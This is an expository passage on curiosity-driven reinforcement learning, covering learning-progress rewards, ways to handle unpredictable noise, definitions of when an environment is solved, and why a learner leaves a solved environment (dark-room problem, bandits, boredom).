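Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within the same kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself. It stores its experiences as points in a space of sensor readings and motor commands. When a region contains too many points, the method splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. Progress in a region is how far the average of its last 25 or so errors has fallen over 15 attempts. The robot usually picks the action whose region has recently shown the most progress, and sometimes acts at random.

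In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sound. One range of frequencies made the toy move randomly. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. A third made it stop, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds, which was learnable but harder to predict.

The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the sound that brought the toy to it, and later on the sound that stopped the toy. It rarely chose the random option. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder relationship about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. The random robot was ahead at first because it didn't spend time on the easy case.

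Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could move by hitting it. The robot could turn its head, bite and hit, and it tried to predict whether it would see a toy, have something in its mouth or detect something swinging. In one run, it mostly looked around at first, then bit and hit in all directions, and only later aimed its bites and hits at the right toys.

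Runs on the real robot took many hours, so the researchers also built a simulation from recorded data and ran it 200 times. Every run included a period of frequent successful bites, and 78% included one of frequent successful blows, although the robot received no external reward for either. In 34% of runs, the robot went through the full sequence of looking, then aimless actions, then well-aimed ones. The set-up avoided the need for planning because the toys came to rest after each action and the robot considered only its next reward.

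Averaging errors makes measured progress less noisy but slower to detect. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the model has improved by 0.1. The difference between two separate averages of 25 errors then has a standard error of 0.28, so the learner can't reliably detect the improvement. For the improvement to be twice the standard error, each average needs about 800 errors.

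### Learning what error to expect

Neural networks can pool such averages across similar situations. One approach, which *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes, keeps a slowly updated copy of the world model and compares its error with the current model's. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trains a separate error model instead. The learner updates its world model at intervals and keeps a queue of recent situations, actions and errors. The error model trains on the queue and predicts how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been in a given situation. The reward is

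r = (predicted error of the previous model) − (actual error of the current model)

with both errors on a logarithmic scale, so that halving a small error counts as much as halving a large one. For pure static the predicted and actual errors agree on average, and the reward averages out to zero.

Two theorems connect this reward to information gain. One shows that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that under certain conditions it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The other shows that the method needs an expected error, because with the error of a single earlier model, the reward could be negative even when the learner had gained information.

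The connection is loose. A large gain guarantees a large reward, but the reward can also be large when the gain is small. The theorems also assume a simple kind of Gaussian noise and average over every model the learner considered possible, while the error model averages the recent errors of only one model.

The experiments are more convincing than the theory. In a test with images of handwritten digits, a zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. With another method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, this took about 400 steps, and the method gave more reward for the random digits in the meantime.

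In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, the method visited an average of 1,348 across three versions, 7.6% more than the runner-up. It visited the most positions in the version with a wall of static and in the version that showed a random photograph when the learner stood idle, a setup similar to the television with a remote control. In the version without noise, a different method did slightly better.

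The pattern is clearer in MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The noisy version adds an action that freezes the car and returns random readings. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each learner covered.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
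| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but it gave up a lot of coverage in the clean version. Its lead over disagreement is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 percentage points.

On Atari games, the method came first in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders*, while the method that had done best without noise lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for Random Network Distillation. The method's intrinsic reward faded as exploration stalled, then rose sharply again when the learner entered a new part of the game.

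### Subtracting the noise floor

The reward that Bhaskara and Wang derived depends on the noise floor, which a second network, the critic, learns to predict. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the model's remaining error on the same observation. A single error is a poor estimate of the noise floor, but the critic combines many of them and generalises across similar situations. Its task is also easier than the world model's, since it only has to learn how hard something is to predict.

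They tested this on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows new random pixels on every visit. The learner starts on the noisy side of the border. No model can get its average error on the random pixels below about 7.07. The table shows the error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the learner spent there late in training.

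| Basis of the reward | Final error | Late time in learnable half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random Network Distillation on pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Number of visits | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random Network Distillation on position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus learned noise floor | 1.86 | 70.9% |
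| Error minus true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The learner that sought errors finished with a model no better than an untrained one. With the critic, the learner's error came within about 7% of its error when it was given the true noise floor. The critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps.

A learner rewarded for one-step progress did worse than one moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang caution that random moves are unusually effective here, because the learnable half is right next to the start and nothing blocks the way. Their one-step version also uses the simple before-and-after comparison, without the 1991 confidence module, so the result isn't evidence against Schmidhuber's full system.

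The visit-count learner spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random learner did, yet ended with more than twice the error. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the high error to time lost on random cells, but the late steps don't support that explanation.

If the critic sets the noise floor too low for a random cell, the mistake corrects itself because the reward stays high, the learner returns, and the critic gets more data. Setting the floor too high for a learnable cell looks more dangerous, because the reward disappears and the learner has no incentive to come back. This can happen early on, when the critic trains on errors that the world model has not yet reduced. In the experiment, 30% of moves were random, which would have brought the learner back anyway. Random moves may not do so in a large environment, and Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested the method only on the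 grid.

### Looking at the weights instead of the errors

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, look for progress inside the world model. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the error. A running average of recent gradients, the momentum, shows which changes persist. Noise pulls the weights in inconsistent directions and mostly cancels out. The reward for an example is

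r = (1/√d) × Σ |g_i × m_i / s_i|

where d is the number of weights, g_i the example's gradient for weight i, m_i the momentum for that weight, and s_i a scale that stops weights with large gradients from dominating. The reward is high when an example affects weights that are already changing steadily.

Blad and colleagues first let a learner choose among four groups of images whose labels were 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% noise. A reward for error drew it strongly to the noisiest group. With the new reward, it sampled the groups almost equally, so it neither favored nor avoided noise. When all the labels were learnable, it went first to the groups where the error was falling fastest, but it learned no faster than a learner that sampled every group equally. Basing the reward on direct differences in average error produced the same order, but the estimates were unstable and learning was slower.

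The reward made a bigger difference in a set of mazes with two to six rooms, where the learner sees only a small area in front of it. Turning around reveals things the model could not have predicted, so the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept rewarding turns. In the six-room maze, the module was barely better than no curiosity at all. When Blad and colleagues kept the module but replaced its prediction error with their own reward, the learner solved the maze.

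Their other reason for looking at weights is that a network can be learning even when its error isn't falling. Its error sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops abruptly. During the plateau, a learner rewarded for falling error gets nothing, just as it would for looking at the lamp for the hundredth time. The experiments did not include such a plateau, so it remains unknown whether the weights would have given any sign of the coming drop.

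## When is an environment perfectly solved?

A learner stops improving when nothing is left to learn, but it can also stop for other reasons. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of "nothing left to learn". There are at least four, based on prediction, belief, compression and control, and a learner can satisfy one of them and fail the others.

### Four definitions

Here, s is a situation, a is an action, y is the observation that follows, and h is the learner's history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far.

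An environment is solved for prediction when the world model's error is at the noise floor for every transition the learner could reach. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, this means

Σ_y p(y|s,a) × log [p(y|s,a) / q(y|s,a)] = 0, for every reachable s and every a

The sum is the model's average surprise minus the entropy of the noise, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

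It is solved for belief when no sequence of actions has any information gain about the unknown rules θ:

I(θ; y_1, …, y_n | h, a_1, …, a_n) = 0, for every sequence of actions

The definition has to cover sequences of steps because a learner may learn nothing from a single step that still leads somewhere informative. For example, the diver crosses familiar cells to reach an untested one.

It is solved for compression when no program can reproduce the history in fewer bits than the learner's own program m. With C(m, h) for the number of bits,

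C(m, h) = min over all programs m′ of C(m′, h)

It is solved for control when the policy π cannot be improved, so that its regret is zero:

regret = V*(s_0) − V^π(s_0) = 0

Here V^π(s_0) is the average extrinsic reward the policy collects from the starting situation s_0, and V* is the most any policy could collect on average from there.

An environment that is solved for belief is also solved for prediction if the learner has not ruled out the true rules, because all the rules it still considers possible must then predict the same observations. This can fail when the learner is wrongly certain. For example, a learner convinced that a fair coin always lands heads expects to learn nothing from another flip, even though half its predictions are wrong.

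### Solved games

Game theorists use grades of solution that refine the definition for control. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three. An ultra-weak solution proves the result of perfect play by both sides, possibly without showing how to achieve it. For the board game Hex, for example, mathematicians knew that the first player can win, but on large boards they did not know how. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

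Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers after running computers on it almost continuously since 1989. Starting with one piece on the board and adding one at a time, they computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in this database, examining roughly 10^14 positions. Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and their program can get at least a draw against any opponent.

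Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the database covers only one in 13 million of them. A weak solution can leave out most of the rest because its own strategy never leads to them. But if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not include a way to win. A player relying on it could then draw a game that a better player would have won, which is regret in the sense above, even though the game counts as solved.

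*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) reports that Othello, which Schaeffer and colleagues expected to be the next game solved, was weakly solved in 2023. The paper also gives a strong solution for a small version of the one-player puzzle 2048.

### Noughts and crosses against a random opponent

Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, so a strong solution is easy to compute. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Suppose instead that the opponent picks an empty square at random. The learner always moves first and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

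*Tic Tac Oh* (2015), a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, gives the best policy against an opponent that moves at random. The learner opens in a corner and can force a win unless the opponent replies in the centre, which has probability 1/8. If the opponent does, the learner takes a square next to its corner and threatens to complete a row. The opponent blocks with probability 1/6. The learner then blocks the opponent's own threat, which creates a second threat, and the opponent stops that one with probability 1/4. The learner therefore wins with probability 1 − (1/8 × 1/6 × 1/4) = 191/192 and never loses.

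Another policy answers the centre by taking the opposite corner. It never loses either, so both policies are weak solutions of the game, but this one draws once in 96 games instead of once in 192, which gives it a regret of 1/192. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* makes the related point that a machine may beat human novices more often with reckless play than with safe play. The gap between safe play and the best play can be small in practice. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2024), a program that plans for a perfect opponent won 996 of 1,000 games against a random player and drew the other four. The best policy moving first would average 5.2 draws.

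By contrast, a learner that has solved the game for prediction is still surprised by every reply. The opponent chooses among eight squares, then six, four and two, so its replies in a game that fills the board carry 3 + 2.58 + 2 + 1 = 8.58 bits of surprise. No model can average less surprise than that.

A learner can predict perfectly before it knows what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose it thinks the opponent is equally likely to reply at random or to have a fixed favourite reply in each position, and has no idea what the favourites are. For the first reply it gives each of the eight squares a probability of 1/8, which is exactly right. But only 1.5 of its 3 bits of expected surprise are noise, and the other 1.5 are information about the opponent. After seeing one reply, the learner gives that square a probability of 9/16 the next time it reaches the same position, and each of the others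 1/16. If the opponent is random, the average surprise there rises to 3.60 bits, then falls back to 3 once a different reply shows that it has no fixed favourites.

The table applies the definitions to five learners, the first three of which have a long history of games. The compression column counts only the opponent's moves.

| Learner | Prediction | Belief | Compression | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
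| Knows that the opponent is random, but has not worked out how to win | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Follows the best policy by rote and has no model of the opponent | no | no | no | yes |
| Follows the best policy and stores the correct odds separately for every position | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Has not played yet, moves at random and suspects favourite replies | yes | no | no | no |
| Has played one game at random and stored it move by move | no | no | yes | no |

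The third learner fails on compression because one short rule, "every empty square is equally likely", could replace thousands of stored odds. The fourth fails because it has a model but no history to compress. The last one passes because a single game is too short to justify a rule. If the learner treats all nine squares as equally likely, four replies take 12.68 bits to encode. A rule that excludes occupied squares would save 4.1 bits, but writing down the rule might take 60, so it would reduce the total only from the fifteenth full-length game onward.

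The first row matters most for machines that learn games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the game-playing system AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero learned from the rules and practice against itself, without human games. Both the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet training produced a large network and superhuman play. Classical information theory counts almost none of this as new information, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything from the rules at once. Real learners have to do that work, so a game can count as solved under the definition for belief before the first move, when the policy still has everything to learn.

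### Reward for compression progress

The compression definition is part of a theory of curiosity in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008). The theory starts with a learner that stores its entire history and keeps looking for shorter programs that reproduce it. Schmidhuber argues that storing everything is realistic because a human brain could store about 100,000 bits per second over a lifetime. Any regularity in the history can shorten the program. For example, the law of gravity shortens the description of every recorded falling apple.

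His basic measure of a program's quality is its length in bits:

C(m, h) = l(m)

Because m must reproduce the history exactly, its length includes the corrections for every observation it would otherwise get wrong. A more powerful model therefore helps only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds in rules.

Length alone favours short programs that take forever to run. A second measure adds the running time τ:

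C(m, h) = l(m) + log τ(m, h)

With logarithms to base 2, halving the running time lowers the score as much as shortening the program by one bit. A program of 1,000 bits that needs 2^40 steps scores 1,040, and one of 1,015 bits that needs 2^20 steps scores 1,035. The learner should keep the second program because its score is lower, even though it is longer.

The intrinsic reward is the improvement from the old program to the new one, and both have to encode the same history:

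r(t+1) = C(m_t, h_{t+1}) − C(m_{t+1}, h_{t+1})

Suppose the learner has played 100 full-length games of noughts and crosses with a model that gives all nine squares equal odds. Encoding the opponent's moves takes 1,268 bits. The learner then discovers that the opponent never picks an occupied square and adds a 60-bit rule to the model. The moves now take 858.5 bits, or 918.5 with the rule included, so the learner's reward is 1,268 − 918.5 = 349.5 bits.

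The learner must compare the old and new programs on the same history. If it had compared the old encoding of 100 games with the new encoding of 150, it would have recorded a loss of 80 bits despite making a real discovery, because there was more to encode. After the discovery, each further full-length game adds 8.58 bits to the description but no reward, because the old and new programs are now the same.

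Schmidhuber calls data interesting to the extent that the learner's description of it is currently getting shorter, so a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring.

Computing the reward takes a lot of computation because the learner must run both programs it is comparing on its entire, growing history. Schmidhuber suggests doing this separately from acting, partly during "sleep", but the reward may then arrive long after the actions that earned it, and the policy must learn which actions those were. Schmidhuber (2010) acknowledges in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that the systems built up to then had used only parts of the history.

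### Why the learner cannot know that it has finished

No program can calculate the length of the shortest description of every possible history. If one could, a programmer could use it in a second program that goes through all possible histories in order, measures each one, and prints the first whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. The second program might be only 10,000 bits long, and it would itself be a description of the history it prints, which is a contradiction.

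The learner can still approach the shortest description by running all programs shorter than its current best side by side. Whenever one of them prints the history and stops, that program becomes the new best. But some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them. A program that has been running for a year may print the history tomorrow or run forever, so the learner never knows whether its current best is the shortest.

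A learner also cannot prove that it has found the shortest program for its history, unless that history is very simple. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem (1974) shows that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than L bits, although this is true of nearly all strings. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand. A learner whose program is longer than L bits therefore cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

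Including running time in the score makes it possible in principle to prove that no better program exists. If the current program scores B, a better one of length l must finish within 2^(B − l) steps, so the learner can run every candidate for that long and then stop. The check takes about B × 2^B steps. For a score of 1,000, that is about 10^304 steps, so the check is impractical.

Certification is more realistic for control in a small game with known rules, because a computer can check every position. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) does this for six levels of play and calls them strongly solved. For its two games on standard boards, it has only statistical evidence and claims none of the three kinds of solution. A learner that has to discover the rules as it goes has no complete list of positions to check.

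### Three reasons for zero progress

A learner that cannot prove it has solved an environment cannot infer this from a lack of progress either, because progress is also zero in a hopeless environment and on a plateau that the learner would get past if it kept trying.

Suppose a learner observes three displays, each showing an endless series of zeros and ones. The first series comes from a fair coin. The other two come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long series that looks random. One seed is 40 bits long and the other is 128. The learner has the generator's algorithm but not the seeds, and it assigns a probability of 1/2 to both 0 and 1 at every step.

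All three displays give the learner 1 bit of surprise per digit and no measurable progress. The coin is solved, since 1 bit is its noise floor. The generators' true noise floor is zero, because anyone with the seed could predict every digit. If the learner tests a million seeds per second, it will find the 40-bit seed after about six days on average. It can then compress a record of a million digits to the generator's program plus 40 bits, which will probably earn it the largest reward it ever gets. Finding the 128-bit seed the same way would take about 5 × 10^24 years. Until the learner finds the 40-bit seed, its reward is zero and nothing in its record of rewards or errors distinguishes the three displays.

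Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a good generator stretches a seed of k bits into n digits, the series contains only k bits of information for an observer with unlimited time. For any observer limited to a reasonable running time (one that grows no faster than some power of the seed length), it contains almost n bits of randomness and almost no structure. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. Some hidden structure is easier to find. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical learner although a very short program computes them all.

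His theory does not resolve the ambiguity. The learner is supposed to lose interest in data that it cannot yet compress and, judging by its experience so far, probably will not be able to. It also loses interest if its effort would be more productive elsewhere. This policy is sensible, but a learner that follows it would leave the 40-bit display on the first day.

Past progress is a more reliable guide to future progress when an environment's appearance indicates whether it can be learned. In Schmidhuber's example, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. After opening a few of each, the policy can learn to go to the next unopened red box. On tasks that the learner can pass or fail, its success rate distinguishes tasks it always solves from those it never solves, but doesn't show whether an unsolved task is impossible or just needs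 another week of training.

### Solved for which learner?

The noise floor depends on the world model, so whether an environment counts as solved by that measure does too. Take a light that repeats red, red, green, green. For a model that remembers only the last flash, red and green are always equally likely to come next, so its surprise stays at 1 bit. A critic that estimates the noise floor from this model's errors would also settle on 1 bit. A model that remembers the last two flashes can predict every colour, so its surprise falls to zero. The light is solved for the smaller model in the sense that the model's predictions cannot improve, but it would become unsolved if an engineer enlarged the model's memory.

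Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + average surprise under P

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract, and the remaining surprise measures what is random for that observer. A larger time limit can move bits from randomness to structure, so a claim that an environment is solved should come with a budget.

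The data that the learner's own policy collects matter just as much. The Mario player stuck at its pit may predict every screen it sees without seeing the rest of the level. Chance can also hide part of an environment. In noughts and crosses, the best policy draws on average only once in 192 games, so after 192 games there is a 37% chance that the learner has never seen a draw, and it might then conclude that it always wins. The definitions for prediction and belief avoid this problem by covering everything the learner could reach, but the learner's measured error covers only the part it has reached.

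A solution can also stop working when the rules or surroundings change. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) finds that, on a 4 by 7 board, forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position changes the result of perfect play. In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) warn that rewards for learning progress can make a learner overfit to its current environment. To illustrate the danger of specialising, they imagine a learner in the game *Minecraft* that seeks control over its surroundings. It builds a wooden fortress suited to a forest, which would be of little use if the learner later moved to a desert.

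The learner may also forget an environment that has stayed the same. Suppose it learns to describe one room in 30 fewer bits, forgets how while it trains in a second room, and relearns when it returns. If it measures progress on its whole history, as Schmidhuber proposes, it loses 30 bits of reward by forgetting and regains them by relearning, so repeating the cycle gains nothing. If it measures progress only in the room it is in, it gains 30 bits on every return and is never penalized for forgetting, so the first room never becomes boring, however many times the learner has solved it.

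## What makes a learner leave a solved environment?

Suppose a learner is in a room that it has solved by all four definitions, and the room has a door out. Whether the learner leaves depends more on how it ranks the unknown place behind the door than on having solved the room. The table compares four learners that differ only in what they aim for.

| Aim | Behaviour in the solved room | What makes it leave |
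| --- | --- | --- |
| As little surprise as possible | Stays | Built-in expectations that the room violates, or a value placed on information |
| A fixed outside reward | Repeats the best action | The prospect of more reward outside |
| Learning progress | Has no preference | The prospect of progress outside |
| Learning progress, with a penalty for boredom | Loses reward at every step | Any place it ranks above the room, including an untried one |

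### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things survive by avoiding surprise, in the technical sense. An organism cannot calculate its surprise exactly, so it reduces its free energy, an upper bound on surprise that it can calculate. It can do this by changing its predictions to fit its sensations, or by acting to bring about the sensations it predicts.

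An organism that minimizes surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it, but real animals explore and play. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, distinguishes the entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), from the average surprise under the organism's model, H(s|m). H(s) is lowest in a dark room, but H(s|m) depends on the model m, which includes the organism's inherited body and instincts. An animal whose ancestors lived in daylight does not expect unbroken darkness, so darkness surprises it. Some cave animals stay in the dark because they do expect it.

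Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,024 at each look and splits the rest equally among eight meadow sights. Darkness then brings 10 bits of surprise per look, and a meadow sight brings about 3. An animal that minimizes surprise should therefore leave the dark room for the meadow, even though the meadow is more varied.

The result reverses if the animal learns from the room. Suppose its model is a tally of what it has seen, starting with 1,024 looks, one of them dark. After another 127 looks at darkness, darkness is more probable than any single meadow sight, and the animal should stay. Friston's answer therefore requires some expectations that experience does not easily change. Friston and colleagues attribute these expectations to slower processes, especially evolution, which shapes the model over generations.

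Thornton, the information theorist, objected that the principle is true by definition if scientists can attribute any expectations they like to an animal, but if they can attribute none, it again implies that the animal should stay in a dark room. *The Problems with Prediction* makes the related objection that a theory that replaces desires with predictions has trouble separating what is probable for a creature from what is valuable to it.

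Sun and Firestone (2020) extend the charge of emptiness in *The Dark Room Problem*, arguing that hunger does not solve the problem because a person lying in the dark can predict growing hunger. A thirsty person who predicts drinking can remove the prediction error either by drinking or by dropping the prediction, which may be easier. People who fast or go on hunger strike seem to drop even the predictions that might be thought impossible to drop.

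The remaining option is that the creature predicts "I don't linger in dark rooms". This prediction makes it leave, but Sun and Firestone compare it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's explanation of talking to oneself as "self-reinforcement". Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation fits any behaviour. One could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

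Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that organisms hold optimistic predictions with varying confidence. Even in a famine, an animal expects adequate blood sugar so firmly that it looks for food instead of revising the expectation. A hunger striker temporarily holds a social belief more confidently than the bodily one. Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that confidence comes from inheritance, habit and other people, so the theory makes testable predictions once a scientist has specified the organism and its surroundings.

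Sun and Firestone answered in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that optimistic predictions are predictions of what one wants, so the theory still relies on desires. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat satisfy every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the theory. It seems to imply that people who expect to drink too much at a party should drink more to make the prediction come true, but such people sometimes ask their friends to stop them.

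Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), is that organisms minimise prediction error over the long run. Leaving the room causes errors now but prevents larger ones later. The theory expresses this through the expected free energy of a plan, which in simplified form is

expected free energy = mismatch with expected sensations − expected information gain

The organism picks the plan with the lowest score. Suppose the solved room scores 0, and an unfamiliar corridor behind the door has a mismatch of 2 bits but offers 3 bits of information. The corridor scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the organism goes there. Once it has learned everything about the corridor, the corridor's score rises to 2 and the organism prefers its room again. The organism leaves because of the information term, which is the same information gain that some curious machines already use as a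 reward.

Sun and Firestone object that the reply doesn't specify whether the long run is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also point out that people replay favourite songs, and that terminally ill patients take the trips they always dreamed of, though they have little prospect of making better predictions later. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, and describe the free-energy principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis. Klein, a philosopher who sided with Sun and Firestone, adds that a theory of motivation must work within the brain's limits of space, speed and energy as well as get the behaviour right.

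Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, examined the paradox with a simulated agent. They blame it mainly on the assumption that an agent needs an accurate model of its world. Their earlier light-seeking agent, described in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), behaved adaptively even though its simple model bore little resemblance to its surroundings. Such a model can predict the sensations that go with success, and the agent then acts to bring them about. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) makes the same point about models that predict rewarding states.

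The objection that this explanation is empty matters less to an engineer than to a psychologist, because the engineer can choose what the machine expects. But those expectations then guide the machine's behaviour as a reward would in another design. Without suitable expectations, or a term in its objective for gaining information, a machine that minimises surprise has no reason to leave a solved environment.

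### Repeating the best option

A learner that maximises a fixed outside reward explores only as long as it expects exploring to pay off. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. Suppose the left lever always pays 6. The right lever either pays 10 every time or never pays, and the learner thinks there is a 20% chance that it pays. A single pull settles the matter. With N pulls left, starting with the right lever earns on average

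0.2 × 10N + 0.8 × 6(N − 1) = 6.8N − 4.8

compared with 6N for staying on the left. Trying the right lever is better whenever N is more than 6. With 100 pulls left, the averages are 675.2 and 600, so the learner tries it once. It then pulls whichever lever is better another 99 times. Nothing in the calculation makes the last of those pulls worth less than the first.

If the rewards are random, the learner may stop exploring before it has found the better lever. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.6, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, which the learner considers equally likely. With three pulls, it does best to start with the right lever. If that pull gives no reward, its estimate for the right lever drops to 0.375, and it should use the other two pulls on the left. If the right lever's probability is actually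 0.9, the learner will abandon it this way one time in ten.

A sensible reward maximiser tries the other lever because doing so might help it get more reward later. As searching brings smaller returns, the learner searches less, and eventually it uses the best known method every time. Human boredom seems to be different. According to one view of human values, people want a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake. Evolution may have produced this desire because it made our ancestors explore, but people now have it even when exploring brings no other benefit.

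On the same view, boredom applies mostly to activities of middling scale. People tire of replaying the same level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time, but they don't tire of breathing or of changing their minds when they see new evidence. A machine with this sort of boredom would need a rule for which experiences count as the same. If it compared pixels, a change of colour would keep it interested, and if it only recognised "playing a video game", even a completely different game would bore it.

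The view may overstate how much people want novelty, since many happily play the same racing game thousands of times. Perhaps they notice finer details each time, or enjoy facing new opponents. But if differences that small count as novelty, almost any repetition is novel, and the claim that people seek novelty becomes as hard to test as a prediction about dark rooms.

### When every reward is zero

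A learner rewarded for progress earns nothing in a solved room, but this alone does not send it elsewhere. Its policy compares actions by their value:

value of an action = progress now + γ × value of the best action afterwards

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the learner expects no progress in the room and none outside it, every action has a value of zero.

The learner's next action depends on how the program breaks ties. It may press the same button forever if it picks the first action on a list, but it will eventually leave by chance if it picks at random. Suppose a learner moves at random along a corridor, starting at a wall at one end, with a door at the other. It needs 400 steps on average to reach the door if the door is 20 steps away, and a million if it is 1,000 steps away. A neural network may lose its old skills in the meantime, as the Mario player did.

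The tie breaks as soon as the learner expects progress elsewhere. If it expects 3 bits behind a door 20 steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, heading for the door has a value of 3 × 0.99^20 ≈ 2.45 bits. With no penalty for moving, even a thousandth of a bit would be enough to make it leave. If the energy used in each step reduced its reward by 0.2 bits, the discounted penalties would total about 3.6 bits, and the learner would do better to stay.

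The learner needs some basis for this expectation. If it has trained its value estimate only on the solved room, the estimate may be zero for every place, including ones it has never seen. One remedy is to start with high estimates for untried actions, so that the learner has to try them before it lowers the estimates. It can also use differences between several world models' predictions of what lies behind the door, or its past experience with similar doors. Van de Cruys and colleagues similarly suggest that people prefer rich environments to dark rooms partly because they expect to reduce their errors quickly in rich ones.

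A learner rewarded for progress can also avoid a solved room after it changes and its old solution stops working. Suppose someone rewires the switches, and the learner's error jumps from 0.1 to 0.8. Its measured progress is −0.7, so it avoids the room just when there is something new to learn. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose using the absolute value of progress, which would make the reward 0.7.

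Rewarding a learner for the absolute change in its average error makes noise harder to handle. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, two averages of 25 errors differ by 0.23 on average, even when nothing has changed. These absolute differences don't cancel out because they are never negative, so the learner would keep earning reward from random fluctuations.

### Boredom as a signal of its own

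One psychological account of boredom would give a learner a reason to leave a solved environment. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, summarise a model by Robert Kurzban and colleagues in which boredom signals an opportunity cost and pushes a person to drop a task when the mental resources it occupies could achieve more elsewhere.

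A simple version for machines subtracts the learner's recent average progress per step, ρ, from its reward:

r = progress − ρ

If the learner was gaining 0.5 bits per step before it solved the room, each further step there earns a reward of −0.5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of staying forever is −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. An untried door still has its starting value of zero, so the learner goes through the door.

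The penalty works only because the learner hasn't yet applied it to the place behind the door. Subtracting 0.5 from every step in every place would leave the ranking unchanged. In effect, boredom makes the learner optimistic about places it doesn't know, until it has found them all equally dull and is indifferent again. The learner also has limited time to leave, because ρ is a recent average and falls towards zero as the dull spell continues.

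Yu and colleagues build boredom in another way. Their learner has two predictors. The forward model P(s′|s,a) is an ordinary world model. The meta-model Q(s′|s) also predicts the next situation s′, but without seeing the action, so it learns what the learner usually brings about. The gap between them is

L = Σ P(s′|s,a) × log [P(s′|s,a) / Q(s′|s)]

with the sum taken over all possible next situations. Training the meta-model narrows the gap, which is the algorithm's version of boredom: an outcome loses its value as it becomes routine. The policy's reward is the amount by which each update narrows the gap:

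r = L(before the update) − L(after the update)

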